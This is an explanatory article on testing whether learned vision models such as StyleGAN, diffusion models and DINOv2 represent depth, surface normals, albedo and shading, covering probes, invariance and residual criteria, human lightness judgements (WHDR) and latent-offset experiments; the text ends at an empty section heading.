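# Testing what learned vision models represent about lighting and geometry

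## Intrinsic images, learned representations and probes

A photograph records how much light reached the camera from each visible point of a scene, but not why some points sent more light than others. In their 1978 paper *Recovering Intrinsic Scene Characteristics from Images*, Barrow and Tenenbaum, two computer-vision researchers at SRI International, printed a photograph of a wall, a chart and a cart. The wall and the chart vary in brightness because the light falls on them unevenly. The paper also included two maps of the same scene made with a laser rangefinder, which measures distance and apparent reflectance directly. The maps contain no shadows, and show the distance to each point and the share of light that each surface reflects.

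A neural network that takes in or generates pictures may learn to represent distance, paint and light as separate quantities, even if it was trained on pictures without rangefinder readings. Or it may learn only regularities of pixels, such as that walls tend to be pale and dark patches tend to lie under carts. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) raised this question about an image generator in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, and Ding (2026) raises it about eight vision models of several types in *Beyond the Training Cameras*. Ding calls the evidence mixed, since generated objects, shadows and perspective can agree with a single viewpoint, yet generators still make geometric mistakes. The question also matters in practice because a generator that represents the viewpoint could draw a scene consistently, and users might be able to steer it to a new camera position.

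### Four maps and one equation

Barrow and Tenenbaum proposed that early vision, in an animal or a machine, should turn a picture into a set of maps, which they called intrinsic images. Each map is aligned with the picture pixel for pixel and gives one property of the surface visible at each point. Four of these maps matter for the experiments on learned models.

Depth is the distance from the camera to the visible surface, along the line of sight. The surface normal is the direction the surface faces at a point. Normals can be computed from how depth changes between neighbouring pixels, but Barrow and Tenenbaum kept both maps because some visual cues give information about distance and others about orientation. Albedo, or reflectance, is the fraction of incoming light that a surface reflects in each colour channel. Shading is the light that reaches each visible surface point, which depends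 on the shape of the surface, the light sources and any shadows.

The basic image model says that the brightness of a pixel equals the albedo there times the shading there:

I = A × S

Barrow and Tenenbaum wrote L = I × R, where I is the illumination, not the image. Later methods still use this relation. Janner, Wu and colleagues built a network around it in *Self-Supervised Intrinsic Image Decomposition* (2017), and *FlowIID* (2026), a recent decomposition method, estimates the shading and then divides the image by the shading to get the albedo.

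Shading can be unpacked further. Barrow and Tenenbaum worked with a simplified outdoor world: matte surfaces, a distant sun of strength E₁ in direction ℓ, and an even skylight of strength E₀. For a surface with normal n, their equations give

S = E₀ + E₁ (n · ℓ) in sunlight, and S = E₀ in shadow.

The product n · ℓ is the cosine of the angle between the normal and the direction of the sun. It is 1 where the surface directly faces the sun and falls to 0 where the light only grazes it. If the sun moves, S changes, but albedo, depth and normals stay the same. An edge in a picture can come from a change in paint or from a change in the surface's angle to the light, as Adelson and Pentland illustrate.

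Computing the picture from the maps is easy, but recovering the maps is hard because each brightness value has to be separated into several quantities. Suppose a sheet of black paper reflects 5% of the light and a white sheet reflects 90%. If the black sheet lies in sunlight 20 times as strong as the shade on the white one, it sends 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 units of light to the camera and the white sheet sends 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The black paper is then brighter in the picture, though people looking at such a scene still see black paper and white paper. Any brightness fits infinitely many combinations of albedo, light and orientation, and the same is true of whole pictures. Janner and colleagues show a porcelain vase with three different sets of maps that all recombine into exactly the same image.

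Barrow and Tenenbaum argued that this ambiguity can be resolved only by making assumptions about the world, such as that surfaces are mostly continuous, paint is often uniform, and light usually varies smoothly except at shadow edges. Their example is a painted wall whose brightness changes gradually. The wall's straight edge suggests that it is flat, so the change must come from the light. Seen through a tube that hides the edge, the same patch could equally be a surface curving away. Even in their simplified world, the assumptions leave some ambiguity. A region in shadow has the same brightness whatever its shape, and when the strength of the light is unknown, albedo can be recovered only up to a common scale, because doubling every albedo and halving the light leaves the image unchanged. The equation also applies only to matte surfaces, and gloss, transparency and visible lamps need extra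 terms.

A network trained on millions of pictures could learn these same assumptions as statistical regularities. This makes it harder to distinguish regularities of pixels from a description of the scene, because a good description must also rest on regularities. The dispute is over what form these regularities take inside the network and how the network uses them.

### What there is to look at inside a network

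A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer uses weights fixed during training to turn one array of numbers into another. A layer's output for a particular input is called its activations. The weights are the same for every picture, so anything the network computes about a particular scene must be in the activations. In vision models, the activations usually form a grid in which each cell corresponds to a patch of the picture and holds a list of numbers, one per channel.

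A generator also has a latent code, the vector or grid of numbers from which it produces an image. The code's form depends on the type of generator.

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator makes pictures and a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones, with each training against the other. StyleGAN, the best-known example, makes a picture in a single pass. A mapping network turns a random vector z into a latent code w, and a synthesis network turns w into a picture, adding some random noise along the way for fine variation (Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem, 2023, *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*). The code w acts on every layer of the synthesis network, and experimenters can give each layer its own version of w for finer control.

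A diffusion model is trained to predict the noise that has been added to pictures. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. Stable Diffusion, the model that Chen and colleagues studied, does this on a compressed version of the picture called the latent code. An autoencoder shrinks the image to a smaller grid with four channels, the network removes noise from that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The network runs at every step, so the same layer has different activations early and late in the process, and anyone examining them has to choose a step as well as a layer.

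A self-supervised encoder converts a picture into features that other programs can use. It trains without human labels, often by filling in hidden patches of a picture. DINOv2 and the masked autoencoder (MAE) are examples. CLIP and SigLIP are also encoders, but they learn from pictures paired with text, so "trained on pictures alone" is only roughly true of them. The same is true of generators that work from a written prompt. But captions seldom contain much information about depth or the angle of the light, so the puzzle of how these models learn about them is much the same.

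The type of model limits which images a tester can use. An encoder accepts any photograph, including one with measured depth. A diffusion model can also take an existing image. Ding compresses computer-rendered images, adds noise and feeds the result to the network. StyleGAN has no input for photographs, so testers mostly use images it has generated, which have no underlying scene to measure. The reference must then come from another model's predictions. Researchers call these predictions pseudo-ground truth, and they contain that model's errors.

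### Probes, decomposition tests and interventions

A probe is a small predictor that an experimenter trains to read a property from a frozen model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines this formally. A model f maps an input x to an output, f_l(x) denotes its activations at layer l, and the probe g maps f_l(x) to an estimate of the property z. Training changes only g. A linear probe computes only weighted sums of the activations. The depth probe of Chen and colleagues multiplies each channel by one learned weight, adds the results within each grid cell and enlarges the grid of sums to the size of the picture. A good score shows that the activations and the property are associated in the test pictures. But the score also depends on g and the labelled data, so experimenters add comparisons such as control tasks, which have arbitrary labels, to see how much the probe can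 learn by itself.

A decomposition test obtains intrinsic images from a model and checks them against each other, the input image or a reference. Bhattad and colleagues searched for a change to StyleGAN's latent code that makes it output a picture's albedo map instead of the picture, and ran similar searches for shading, depth and normals. Two checks need no measured ground truth. Albedo times shading should closely reproduce the picture, and albedo, depth and normals should stay the same when only the light changes. These checks rely on physical relations between the maps, whereas a probe needs labels for both training and testing. However, Bhattad and colleagues still needed other models' predictions to find the changes to the latent code.

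An intervention is a change that an experimenter makes to a model's activations to see whether its later computation or output changes accordingly. One version deletes information. Let h be an activation vector and u the direction that a linear probe uses. The experimenter replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · u / ‖u‖²) u

and lets the rest of the network run. The new vector has no component along u, so that probe can no longer read anything from it. Another version rewrites the information. Chen and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe reported the main object at a shifted position, then let the generator continue and checked where the object ended up. Interventions can mislead in both directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that unchanged behaviour after a deletion does not prove the information idle, because the network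 may hold a second copy. A change in behaviour, for its part, may come from other features that the edit disturbed.

### Five claims behind one word

Machine-learning researchers use the word "represent" freely, often for anything between a network's input and output. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that this usage is too loose to explain much, and proposes that an internal state represents a feature if four conditions hold: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink available where it was printed. People don't use the information about the ink to choose a route, so the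 map represents only the streets. Yetman writes about language models, but the conditions apply to any system.

Experiments on lighting and geometry require somewhat finer distinctions, because each kind of test supports a different claim. "The model represents X", where X is depth, albedo, light direction or a similar property, may mean any of five things.

1. X can be read out. Some predictor, however elaborate, recovers X from the activations. This is a weak claim. An ordinary depth estimator recovers depth from raw pixels, and nobody concludes from its success that the pixels represent depth.
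2. X can be read out with little added learning. A linear map or one fixed change to the latent code is enough, which suggests that the model had already done most of the work of getting from pixels to X. *Understanding AI from the Inside* draws the same line when it separates a property that is merely computable from a representation from one encoded in it.
3. The readout extends to new conditions. An experimenter fits it under some lights, shapes or camera positions and it still works under others. Ding explains why this matters. Within a familiar range of cameras, a predictor can work out the viewing direction from a few visible measurements, such as the apparent size of an object and where its shadow falls.
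4. The model's later computation uses X. Only an intervention bears on this directly. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the reliance on information rather than use as a general problem for probing.
5. The model's outputs respect X. This is a matter of inspecting pictures, with no access to activations. In *Shedding Light* (2026), for example, image models paint matte grey spheres into photographs of rooms for which the true lighting is on record, and the shading on the spheres can be compared with it. (Graphics researchers call such spheres "light probes". They have nothing to do with probes on activations.)

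A model has internalised X if claims 3 and 4 both hold, meaning that it has X in a form that generalises beyond the test's training data and it uses that form in its computation. A high probe score on familiar conditions does not establish either claim.

Claims 2 and 3 each imply claim 1, but otherwise none of the claims implies another. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers held a linguistic property constant throughout a model's training data, which made the property useless for the model's task. A probe could still learn to predict it, so a property can be readable even when there is no reason to expect the model to use it. A network may also rely on X in a form too tangled for a linear probe to read, so a low probe score is poor evidence that X is absent. Plausible shadows in a finished picture might come from a separate quantity inside the model that represents the light,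 or from close imitation of the shadows that such pictures usually contain.

A model can also use a representation to different degrees. In one diffusion model, Ding found that information about the viewing direction passed from one layer to later ones, but editing it changed the objects in the generated picture and not the viewpoint. A model can use a representation even if it is inaccurate. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto that gets the highways right and everything else wrong is still useful to a driver who stays on the highways. Similarly, a model could be using its internal representation of depth to generate pictures even if that depth disagrees with the reference.

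## What the invariance and residual criteria measure

The invariance and residual criteria are the two checks that need no measured ground truth. Each is a formula that can be applied to any model that outputs maps, including StyleGAN or a relighting network trained with the invariance check as a loss. However, a model can score perfectly on both without having separated surface color from lighting.

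### Two formulas

Take one scene, photographed from one position under light 1 and then under light 2, and call the images I₁ and I₂. From I₁ a model estimates albedo Â₁ and shading Ŝ₁, and from I₂ it estimates Â₂ and Ŝ₂. The invariance criterion measures how much the estimated albedo changes:

change = mean over pixels of |Â₁ − Â₂|

The same formula works for depth, and for normals with an angle in place of the difference. The residual criterion needs only one picture:

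residual = mean over pixels of |I − Â × Ŝ|

For a matte scene, both numbers should be close to 0.

Current models often fail the invariance criterion outdoors. For *LightCity*, Bao, Hu and colleagues (2026) rendered a synthetic city under more than 300 skies, from dawn to night, and ran several decomposition models on the same street view under different skies. Two of the models left shadows on the street in their albedo maps, and the albedo visibly changed with the sky. A diffusion model the team trained partly on LightCity gave steadier albedo. They show this with example images, so it is hard to say how large the improvement is.

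The residual is easier to make small. Forsyth and Rock (2020), in *Intrinsic Image Decomposition Using Paradigms*, list a small residual among the properties any decomposition should have, and when they left the residual out of their training loss, the network failed so badly that they stopped training. But they describe a correction that shrinks the residual at each pixel of the network's output. For a grey pixel with estimated albedo a, estimated shading s and residual r = I − as, the correction adds rs/(a² + s²) to the albedo and ra/(a² + s²) to the shading. These are the smallest changes that cancel the residual to first order.

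Suppose a pixel's true albedo is 0.8 and its true shading is 0.5, so its brightness is 0.40, and the network estimates 0.5 for both. The residual is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. The correction raises both estimates to 0.65, which makes their product 0.42 and reduces the residual to about 0.02 in magnitude. The albedo estimate is now closer to the true value, but the shading estimate, which was correct, is now wrong. The correction uses no knowledge of the scene, so a small residual may be weak evidence about the model that produced the maps.

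Training results support the same conclusion. Corbi, Serrano-Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Albedo Estimation via Latent Bridge Matching*, trained an albedo model with a loss that included two pixel-level terms, one for error against the true albedo and one for the residual. Giving the residual a tenth of the pixel-level weight only reduced the mean squared albedo error on a benchmark of real objects from 0.0100 to 0.0097. Giving it all of that weight raised the error to 0.0411.

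### The extra term for highlights and lamps

Because I = A × S holds only for matte surfaces, many methods add a term for highlights, visible lamps and other light that the product cannot explain:

I = A × S + R

Bao and colleagues define R as the sum of glossy reflection, light that passes through transparent material, the background and light from glowing surfaces.

If a model can output any R, the residual test cannot detect wrong albedo or shading, because setting R = I − Â × Ŝ makes the equation hold exactly for any  and Ŝ. Requiring R to be positive, because highlights only add light, does not help much. A model could still output an albedo of 0 everywhere and put the whole image into R.

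R therefore needs its own constraint. *The frame-level leakage trap* (Woo, 2026) trains this term (which it calls N, using R for reflectance) to match the difference between an animated film's full rendering and a simpler rendering without gloss or atmospheric effects. *PI-Light* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicts the highlights mainly from surface normals, lighting, roughness and metalness, which ties them to the physical causes of gloss. If neither kind of constraint is available, a tester can at least report how much of the picture's brightness R holds.

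### Two patches under two lights

A folded card has one grey patch on each face, the first with albedo 0.8 and the second with albedo 0.2. Light 1 comes from midway between the faces and gives both patches a shading of 0.5. Light 2 shines straight at the second face, so the shading is 0.25 on the first patch and 1.0 on the second. Multiplying albedo by shading gives image values of (0.40, 0.10) under light 1 and (0.20, 0.20) under light 2. The patches look identical under light 2, although the first has four times the albedo of the second.

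Four decompositions of these images all have a residual of 0:

| Decomposition | Albedo, light 1 | Albedo, light 2 | Shading, light 1 | Shading, light 2 | Change in albedo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 1.0) | 0 |
| A = I, S = 1 | (0.40, 0.10) | (0.20, 0.20) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.15 |
| A = 1, S = I | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.40, 0.10) | (0.20, 0.20) | 0 |
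| An arbitrary albedo | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.8) | (2.0, 0.125) | (1.0, 0.25) | 0 |

If A = I and S = 1, the model has output the image itself as the albedo. Woo points out that this reconstructs the image perfectly without decomposing it. This solution fails the invariance criterion because the copied albedo changes by 0.20 on the first patch and 0.10 on the second. If the model instead outputs the image as the shading, so that A = 1 and S = I, the albedo is a blank white map that never changes. This solution passes both tests, even though the model hasn't separated albedo from shading.

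The last row is worse. It has the paints the wrong way round and still passes. In fact any fixed set of positive numbers can serve as the albedo, as long as the shading is the image divided by those numbers. Dividing one image by the other shows why:

I₁ / I₂ = (A × S₁) / (A × S₂) = S₁ / S₂ = (2, 0.5)

The albedo cancels. Together, the two criteria constrain how the light changed between the pictures and leave the paint completely open.

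A model that processes one picture at a time faces a harder task than someone filling in this table with both pictures at hand. To produce the last row, it must output (0.2, 0.8) from both the image (0.40, 0.10) and the image (0.20, 0.20). A blank map is easy to output every time, but an albedo map that varies across the scene and stays the same under both lights requires some information in the picture that survives the change of light. The model may have separated paint from light, or it may have memorised the scene.

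### What has to be added

To rule out the blank map, a tester must also check that the estimated albedo differs where the paint differs. In the example, the estimated albedo of the first patch should be four times that of the second. This check needs outside knowledge of the paint, from a renderer, a measurement or human judgement.

Dividing the change in albedo by the albedo's contrast (the difference between the patches) also helps, because otherwise a model can lower its score by predicting darker paint. For example, with A = I/10 and S = 10, the change falls from 0.15 to 0.015, though the albedo depends on the light as much as before. Divided by the contrast under light 1, the change is one half in both cases. For a blank map the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, so the map no longer appears to score perfectly.

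Shading must also stay the same when only the paint changes, which is the invariance criterion with paint and light exchanged. One can test this by rendering the scene with different paint under the same light. If the second patch's albedo changes from 0.2 to 0.8, the image under light 1 becomes (0.40, 0.40), but the true shading is still (0.5, 0.5). The solution S = I fails because its shading on that patch rises from 0.10 to 0.40.

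Finally, shading should be predictable from the surface normals and the light. For a matte surface under distant light, Liang and colleagues compute the shading at a point with normal n as

S(n) = ∫ L(ω) max(0, n · ω) dω

Here L(ω) is the light arriving from direction ω, and the integral adds up the light from every direction in front of the surface, weighted by the cosine of its angle to the normal. This weighting blurs the light so strongly that fine detail in L hardly affects S. For example, a sharp image of the sky and a heavily blurred one would shade a matte ball almost identically.

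Spherical harmonics turn this into a short formula. They are a standard set of smooth patterns on a sphere, which play the role there that sine waves play on a line. Write Y_lm for the patterns, where a larger l means finer detail, and L_lm for the amount of each pattern in the light. Then

S(n) ≈ Σ a_l L_lm Y_lm(n), summed over l = 0, 1, 2 and m = −l to l,

with a₀ = π, a₁ = 2π/3 and a₂ = π/4. Nine terms remain, because the sum has one pattern for l = 0, three for l = 1 and five for l = 2. They contain about 99% of the squared strength of the cosine weighting. If the normal has components (x, y, z), the nine terms are

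S ≈ c₀ + c₁x + c₂y + c₃z + c₄xy + c₅yz + c₆xz + c₇(3z² − 1) + c₈(x² − y²)

The first four terms have the same form as Barrow and Tenenbaum's equation for a sunlit surface under an even sky.

A whole picture's shading therefore depends on the normals and only nine numbers for the light (or 27 for coloured light). A tester can fit these numbers to a model's shading map and measure the remaining error. The folded card's two patches are too few for this test because nine free numbers can match any two values. If the first face also has a patch with albedo 0.2, the formula gives that patch the same shading as its neighbour, because they have the same normal. The solution S = I gives the two patches different shading values under light 1, 0.40 and 0.10, which no choice of the nine numbers can produce.

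The formula leaves out cast shadows, nearby lamps and light that bounces between surfaces, so real shading maps never fit it exactly, and a tester has to decide how much misfit to accept. As a training signal, the formula seems to work best when combined with another loss. Liang and colleagues added a loss that compares the predicted shading with shading computed from the normals and the light. That loss alone raised relighting quality from 11.95 to 11.97 decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure on which higher values mean smaller errors. A loss that enforces I = A × S + R raised it to 12.18, and the two losses together raised it to 12.68.

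### What pictures leave open

Some errors pass all of these checks. The simplest is to multiply the albedo A by a positive number k and divide the light S by the same number, which leaves their product unchanged: (kA) × (S / k) = A × S. The value of k can differ between colour channels, so a reddish wall under white light can look exactly like a white wall under reddish light.

Evaluations usually handle this by rescaling. In *Measured Albedo in the Wild*, Wu, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) scale each image's predicted albedo by the single factor that best matches it to the measured albedo, then compute the brightness error. This does not penalize a model that gets every ratio right but the overall scale wrong. In an invariance test, however, rescaling each picture separately can hide a failure. If light 2 were light 1 at half strength, the copied albedo A = I would go from (0.40, 0.10)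 to (0.20, 0.05), and a factor of 2 would make the two maps identical. An invariance test that allows rescaling therefore needs lights that differ in direction or pattern, not just in strength.

The bas-relief ambiguity concerns shape and light. Its name comes from shallow carvings that look fully rounded from the front. For a matte surface under distant light, seen by a distant camera, flattening the surface leaves the picture unchanged if the paint and the light change to match. Let b be the albedo times the normal, and let s be a vector that points towards the light and whose length is the light's strength. Where the light reaches the surface, the brightness is b · s. Flattening all depths by a factor λ gives

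b′ = (b_x, b_y, b_z / λ) and s′ = (s_x, s_y, λ s_z)

and b′ · s′ = b · s, because λ cancels. (A tilt of the whole surface can cancel in a similar way.)

A patch with albedo 0.5 and normal (0.6, 0, 0.8), under light s = (0.5, 0, 0.5), has b = (0.3, 0, 0.4) and brightness 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. Halving the depths gives b′ = (0.3, 0, 0.8) and s′ = (0.5, 0, 0.25), and the brightness is again 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. The patch's tilt away from the camera falls from 37 to 21 degrees, the light's angle from the camera's axis rises from 45 to 63 degrees, and the albedo rises from 0.5 to 0.85.

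This matters for invariance because a single flattened shape with a single altered albedo map reproduces the scene's images under every distant light. The residual is 0, the albedo and depth never change, and the shading follows from the normals. A depth map that stays the same under all lights may therefore still be half as deep as the scene.

However, the flattened version of a carving in one colour would need paint that varies with the surface's tilt. A patch of the same paint that faces the camera directly would go from 0.5 to 1.0 rather than 0.85. A model that has learned that paint is often uniform can reject this solution. The choice then depends on regularities of the world, as Barrow and Tenenbaum argued, and testing it requires measured depth or paint.

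### Human judgements of lightness

Measured paint is scarce, so the most common reference for photographs of real rooms is human opinion. The dataset Intrinsic Images in the Wild contains 5,230 photographs and about 876,000 comparisons between pairs of points. At least five online workers looked at each pair and said which point had the darker surface, or that the two were equal. The weighted human disagreement rate, or WHDR, is the share of these judgements that a model's albedo contradicts:

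WHDR = Σ wᵢ [Jᵢ ≠ Ĵᵢ] / Σ wᵢ

Here Jᵢ is the human judgement on pair i, wᵢ is its confidence weight, and Ĵᵢ is the label computed from the model's albedo estimates. The bracket is 1 when Jᵢ and Ĵᵢ differ and 0 when they agree. Ĵᵢ labels a point "darker" if the other point's estimated albedo is more than 10% higher, and labels the pair "equal" if neither point's albedo exceeds the other's by more than 10%.

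In the two-patch example, the correct human judgment is that the second patch is darker. The blank map makes the patches equal and gets the pair wrong, so WHDR detects a failure that the invariance and residual criteria miss. But the copied albedo A = I gets the pair right under light 1, where its ratio of 4 happens to be right, and wrong only under light 2. WHDR can detect leftover lighting only where the light reverses or hides the difference in paint.

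*Learning Data-driven Reflectance Priors for Intrinsic Image Decomposition* (Zhou, Krähenbühl and Efros, 2015) reports a human WHDR of 7.5%. The scores that Corbi and colleagues collect for recent models run from 34.7% down to 12.9%. Small differences within that range mean little, because when Forsyth and Rock drew 50 random test sets of the standard size, one model's WHDR varied between them with a standard deviation of 0.3%. The ranking of models can also depend on the threshold. In Corbi and colleagues' scores, Marigold does better than IntrinsicDiffusion at the usual 10% threshold (16.7% against 17.9%) but worse at 20% (14.8% against 13.3%).

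The choice of point pairs also affects the ranking. Most pairs in the dataset are close together, and neighbouring points often have the same paint. Zhou and colleagues added distant pairs by inferring that if a is darker than b and b is darker than c, then a is darker than c. The earlier method with the lowest error on the original pairs (a WHDR of 18.1%) had the highest error on the enlarged set (36.6%).

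Even the human answers contain errors, and these tend to fall in shadows, where reliable answers matter most for a test of lighting. In *Objective, Absolute and Hue-aware Metrics for Intrinsic Image Decomposition on Real-World Scenes*, Sato, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025) cast a shadow over a board of known colours and judged 38 pairs by the WHDR procedure. Eight judgements were wrong, especially in the shadow, though one board in one laboratory cannot give a general error rate.

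WHDR also doesn't measure colour. A model can turn a whole wall pink without penalty, because comparisons between points on the wall are still correct. Wu and colleagues found that some methods improved their WHDR while their colour, brightness or texture got worse.

One study measured albedo directly by photographing 434 surfaces in 46 indoor scenes, with and without a grey card of known albedo lying on them. If a card with albedo 0.18 has a brightness of 0.09 in the photograph, the shading there is 0.5, so a surface with a brightness of 0.40 in the same place has albedo 0.8. Fine-tuning three models on these measurements cut the brightness error by 36% on average and the colour error by 18%, but made WHDR about 2% worse. A good WHDR therefore shows that a model ranks surfaces from dark to light roughly as people do, but it is weak evidence that the model's albedo values are accurate.

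Forsyth and Rock describe another failure that WHDR often misses. Many methods leave a shadow partly in the albedo and partly in the shading. If a shadow cuts the light to a quarter, a model might darken both maps by half. The product of the maps is correct, so the residual is 0, and the albedo map may still rank the paints correctly from light to dark. The invariance criterion catches this error because the dark patch in the albedo moves when the shadow moves.

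### Memorised scenes

All of these measures assume that the test scenes are new to the model. Woo examined this assumption on MPI Sintel, an animated film whose renderer supplies exact albedo for 23 scenes. Some earlier studies had divided the film into training and test sets frame by frame, so nearly identical frames from the same scene appeared in both sets. Woo trained three networks under this split and again under a split that held out whole scenes, with three runs for each.

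The frame-level split raised albedo PSNR by 1.6 to 2.0 decibels in all three networks, which made their mean squared error look 31% to 37% lower than it was on new scenes. With longer training the gap reached about 13 decibels, but Woo did not run that comparison under matched conditions and treats it only as an observation.

Leakage between training and test data is a particular danger for the invariance criterion. A network that has memorised a scene can output the stored albedo for any frame of that scene, whatever the light. It would pass the invariance test and match the true albedo even if it could not remove the effects of lighting from an unfamiliar picture. The tester therefore has to hold out whole scenes, not just some of their lightings.

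### Invariant maps and invariant features

Researchers also test a model's internal features for invariance, where it is less informative. Liang and colleagues measured it in DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder. They wanted a training loss that would keep a scene's content fixed while their network changed its lighting, so they looked for features that respond more to content than to light. They compared feature vectors u and v from DINOv2's last layer by cosine similarity, u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

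Two pairs of images that differed in lighting scored 0.98 and 0.97. A pair with the same lighting, in which one image had visibly degraded texture, scored 0.90. When both lighting and texture differed, the score was 0.88. The measurement covers only four images. The team chose the layer because it worked well for their purpose, so other layers may respond to light differently.

A similarity of 0.97 also allows a substantial difference between two feature vectors. Vectors of equal length with cosine similarity c differ by √(2(1 − c)) times that length, which is 20% and 24% for the changes of light and 45% for the damaged texture. The light moved the features about half as far as the damage did, which is far enough that a probe could find information about lighting. *PixIE* (2026), which compares several encoders on dark photographs, notes that absolute cosine values from different models are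 not comparable, so the 0.97 cannot be used to rank DINOv2 against another encoder.

Even a similarity of exactly 1 would not show that DINOv2 represents albedo. A feature that always equals 7 is perfectly invariant, and so is one that records only that the picture contains a sofa. An albedo map must also combine with shading to reproduce the picture, so it can't leave out surface color as long as the shading contains none. A feature vector doesn't have to meet this requirement, so it may have become invariant by discarding surface color along with the lighting.

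*Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) draws a similar distinction between people and ordinary vision models. According to many theories of human vision, the visual system estimates the light in a scene and uses the estimate to compensate for it. The usual way to make a computer model robust is to train it on pictures with artificially varied lighting, which rewards stable answers but does not require estimating the light. On the folded card, recovering (0.8, 0.2) from the image (0.20, 0.20) means dividing by the shading (0.25, 1.0), so a model that does this on unfamiliar scenes must have computed something equivalent to the shading, which is not needed for a feature that represents only "folded card".

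Similarity scores are a poor guide to what features contain, so telling the two cases apart requires examining the features directly. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) compared eight encoders on 8,000 images of hands and found essentially no relation (a rank correlation of 0.03) between how similar two encoders' features were and how closely their probe accuracies matched. The study compared models, not lightings, but the same caution applies. If probes can recover both the albedo and the light from a model's features, the model has kept them separate. If probes can recover neither, the features may be invariant only because they hold little information about the surface.

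## Fixed latent offsets that turn StyleGAN's pictures into intrinsic images

It is easier to see what a model represents about a scene if the model itself outputs maps of properties such as depth. Bhattad and colleagues got StyleGAN to do this without changing its weights. They found a fixed vector that can be added to the latent code of any scene StyleGAN generates to produce a depth map of that scene. Other offsets produce maps of surface normals, albedo and shading.

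### A latent code for every layer

Each layer of StyleGAN's synthesis network rescales its channels to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies each channel by one number and adds another, both computed from the latent code w. For an activation h in channel k,

h′ = γ_k(w) × (h − μ_k) / σ_k + β_k(w)

where μ_k and σ_k are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the picture. The numbers γ_k and β_k are the same at every position. The code therefore sets how strongly each channel contributes to the whole picture, and the pattern of activations within the channels determines where things appear. (Later versions of StyleGAN apply the scaling to the weights instead, but it is still uniform across the picture.)

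When each layer has its own code, researchers call the full set of codes w+. An offset to w+ has 512 numbers per layer, or about 7,000 in total for a standard StyleGAN2 that makes 256×256-pixel pictures. The generator in this experiment has 24.7 million weights.

### The search for an offset

Let G(w+) be the picture that StyleGAN generates from a code, and let P(x) be the map that an existing network, such as a depth estimator, predicts from picture x. The search looks for the offset d that minimises the average over many codes of

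H( G(w+ + d) − P(G(w+)) )

H is the Huber loss, a smoothed form of the L1 loss (the absolute difference). For an error e, it equals e²/2 when |e| is below a threshold δ, and δ(|e| − δ/2) otherwise. The loss grows only linearly for large errors, so a few very wrong pixels do not dominate the search.

In each step of the search, StyleGAN generates a picture from a random code, and the existing network predicts the map for it. StyleGAN then generates a second image from the same code plus the current offset. The search compares this image with the predicted map and adjusts the offset to reduce the difference, without changing StyleGAN's weights. Bhattad and colleagues used 2,000 generated pictures, each once, though about 200 were enough to find the offsets. One search took less than two minutes on a single graphics processor.

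A different network guided the search for each kind of map: ZoeDepth for depth, Omnidata-v2 for normals, and Forsyth and Rock's decomposition network for albedo and shading. These networks are not used after the search. Losses designed for a particular kind of map made little difference, although an angle-based loss slightly improved the normals.

The offset is the same for every scene, so it cannot contain the position of a bed or the slope of a ceiling. Differences between scenes' depth maps must come from each scene's own code and the frozen weights. This is the experiment's main strength, and it supports the claim that depth can be read out of StyleGAN with little added learning.

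The offset's effect inside the generator is less clear. Suppose a generator has separate channels for albedo and shading and multiplies them in its last layers. An offset could set the shading to 1, so that a patch with albedo 0.8 and shading 0.5 would change in brightness from 0.4 to 0.8, its albedo. Another generator might instead have channels for walls, beds and floors, and give each a suitable colour. An offset could recolour beds as near and walls as far, producing a passable depth map of a bedroom even though the generator has no channel for depth.

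Some of the results are hard to explain by repainting alone. The team also found offsets for normals and depth in StyleGANs trained on faces and on churches. A face is mostly one curved surface, so a map with one colour per object would match its normals poorly. In bedrooms, StyleGAN's normals include fine detail around bedside lamps that other networks have trouble predicting.

### Agreement with the reference networks

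Bhattad and colleagues used the predictions of ZoeDepth and Omnidata-v2 as pseudo-ground truth for StyleGAN's bedroom images, and ran several other networks on the same images for comparison. The errors in the table are mean differences from the ZoeDepth and Omnidata-v2 predictions.

| Model | Depth, L1 error | Normals, L1 error | Normals, angular error |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN with an offset | 0.1019 | 0.0834 | 0.1216 |
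| Omnidata-v2 | 0.1237 | (reference) | (reference) |
| Omnidata-v1 | 0.1280 | 0.0501 | 0.0750 |
| X-task consistency | 0.1390 | 0.0502 | 0.0736 |
| X-task baseline | 0.1388 | 0.0511 | 0.0763 |

StyleGAN's depth error is 18% lower than that of the best comparison network, but its L1 error on normals is about two thirds higher than the others'. The comparison networks are three to five times as large as StyleGAN and were trained to predict such maps.

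The depth result is less impressive than it looks, because the search fitted StyleGAN's offset to ZoeDepth's predictions and the evaluation then scored it against predictions from the same model. The other networks had no chance to adapt to ZoeDepth. If ZoeDepth tends to place back walls too far away, an offset that copies this error scores better than a network that places them correctly. The result therefore shows that StyleGAN can imitate ZoeDepth on new pictures, but not that its depth is more accurate than Omnidata's. The comparison of normals has the same bias, but StyleGAN still came last. Omnidata-v1 may have had an advantage there because it is an earlier version of the reference, but the two X-task networks did about as well.

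The comparison also lacks a baseline that doesn't use the picture. Bedrooms look alike, with the floor at the bottom of the frame and a wall at the back, so the average depth map of 2,000 bedrooms might have a fairly low error. Without that baseline's error, it is hard to say how much the 0.1019 result depends on information about the particular room.

For albedo and shading, Bhattad and colleagues give no accuracy scores. They judge these maps by eye and by the residual.

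### The product of two separate searches

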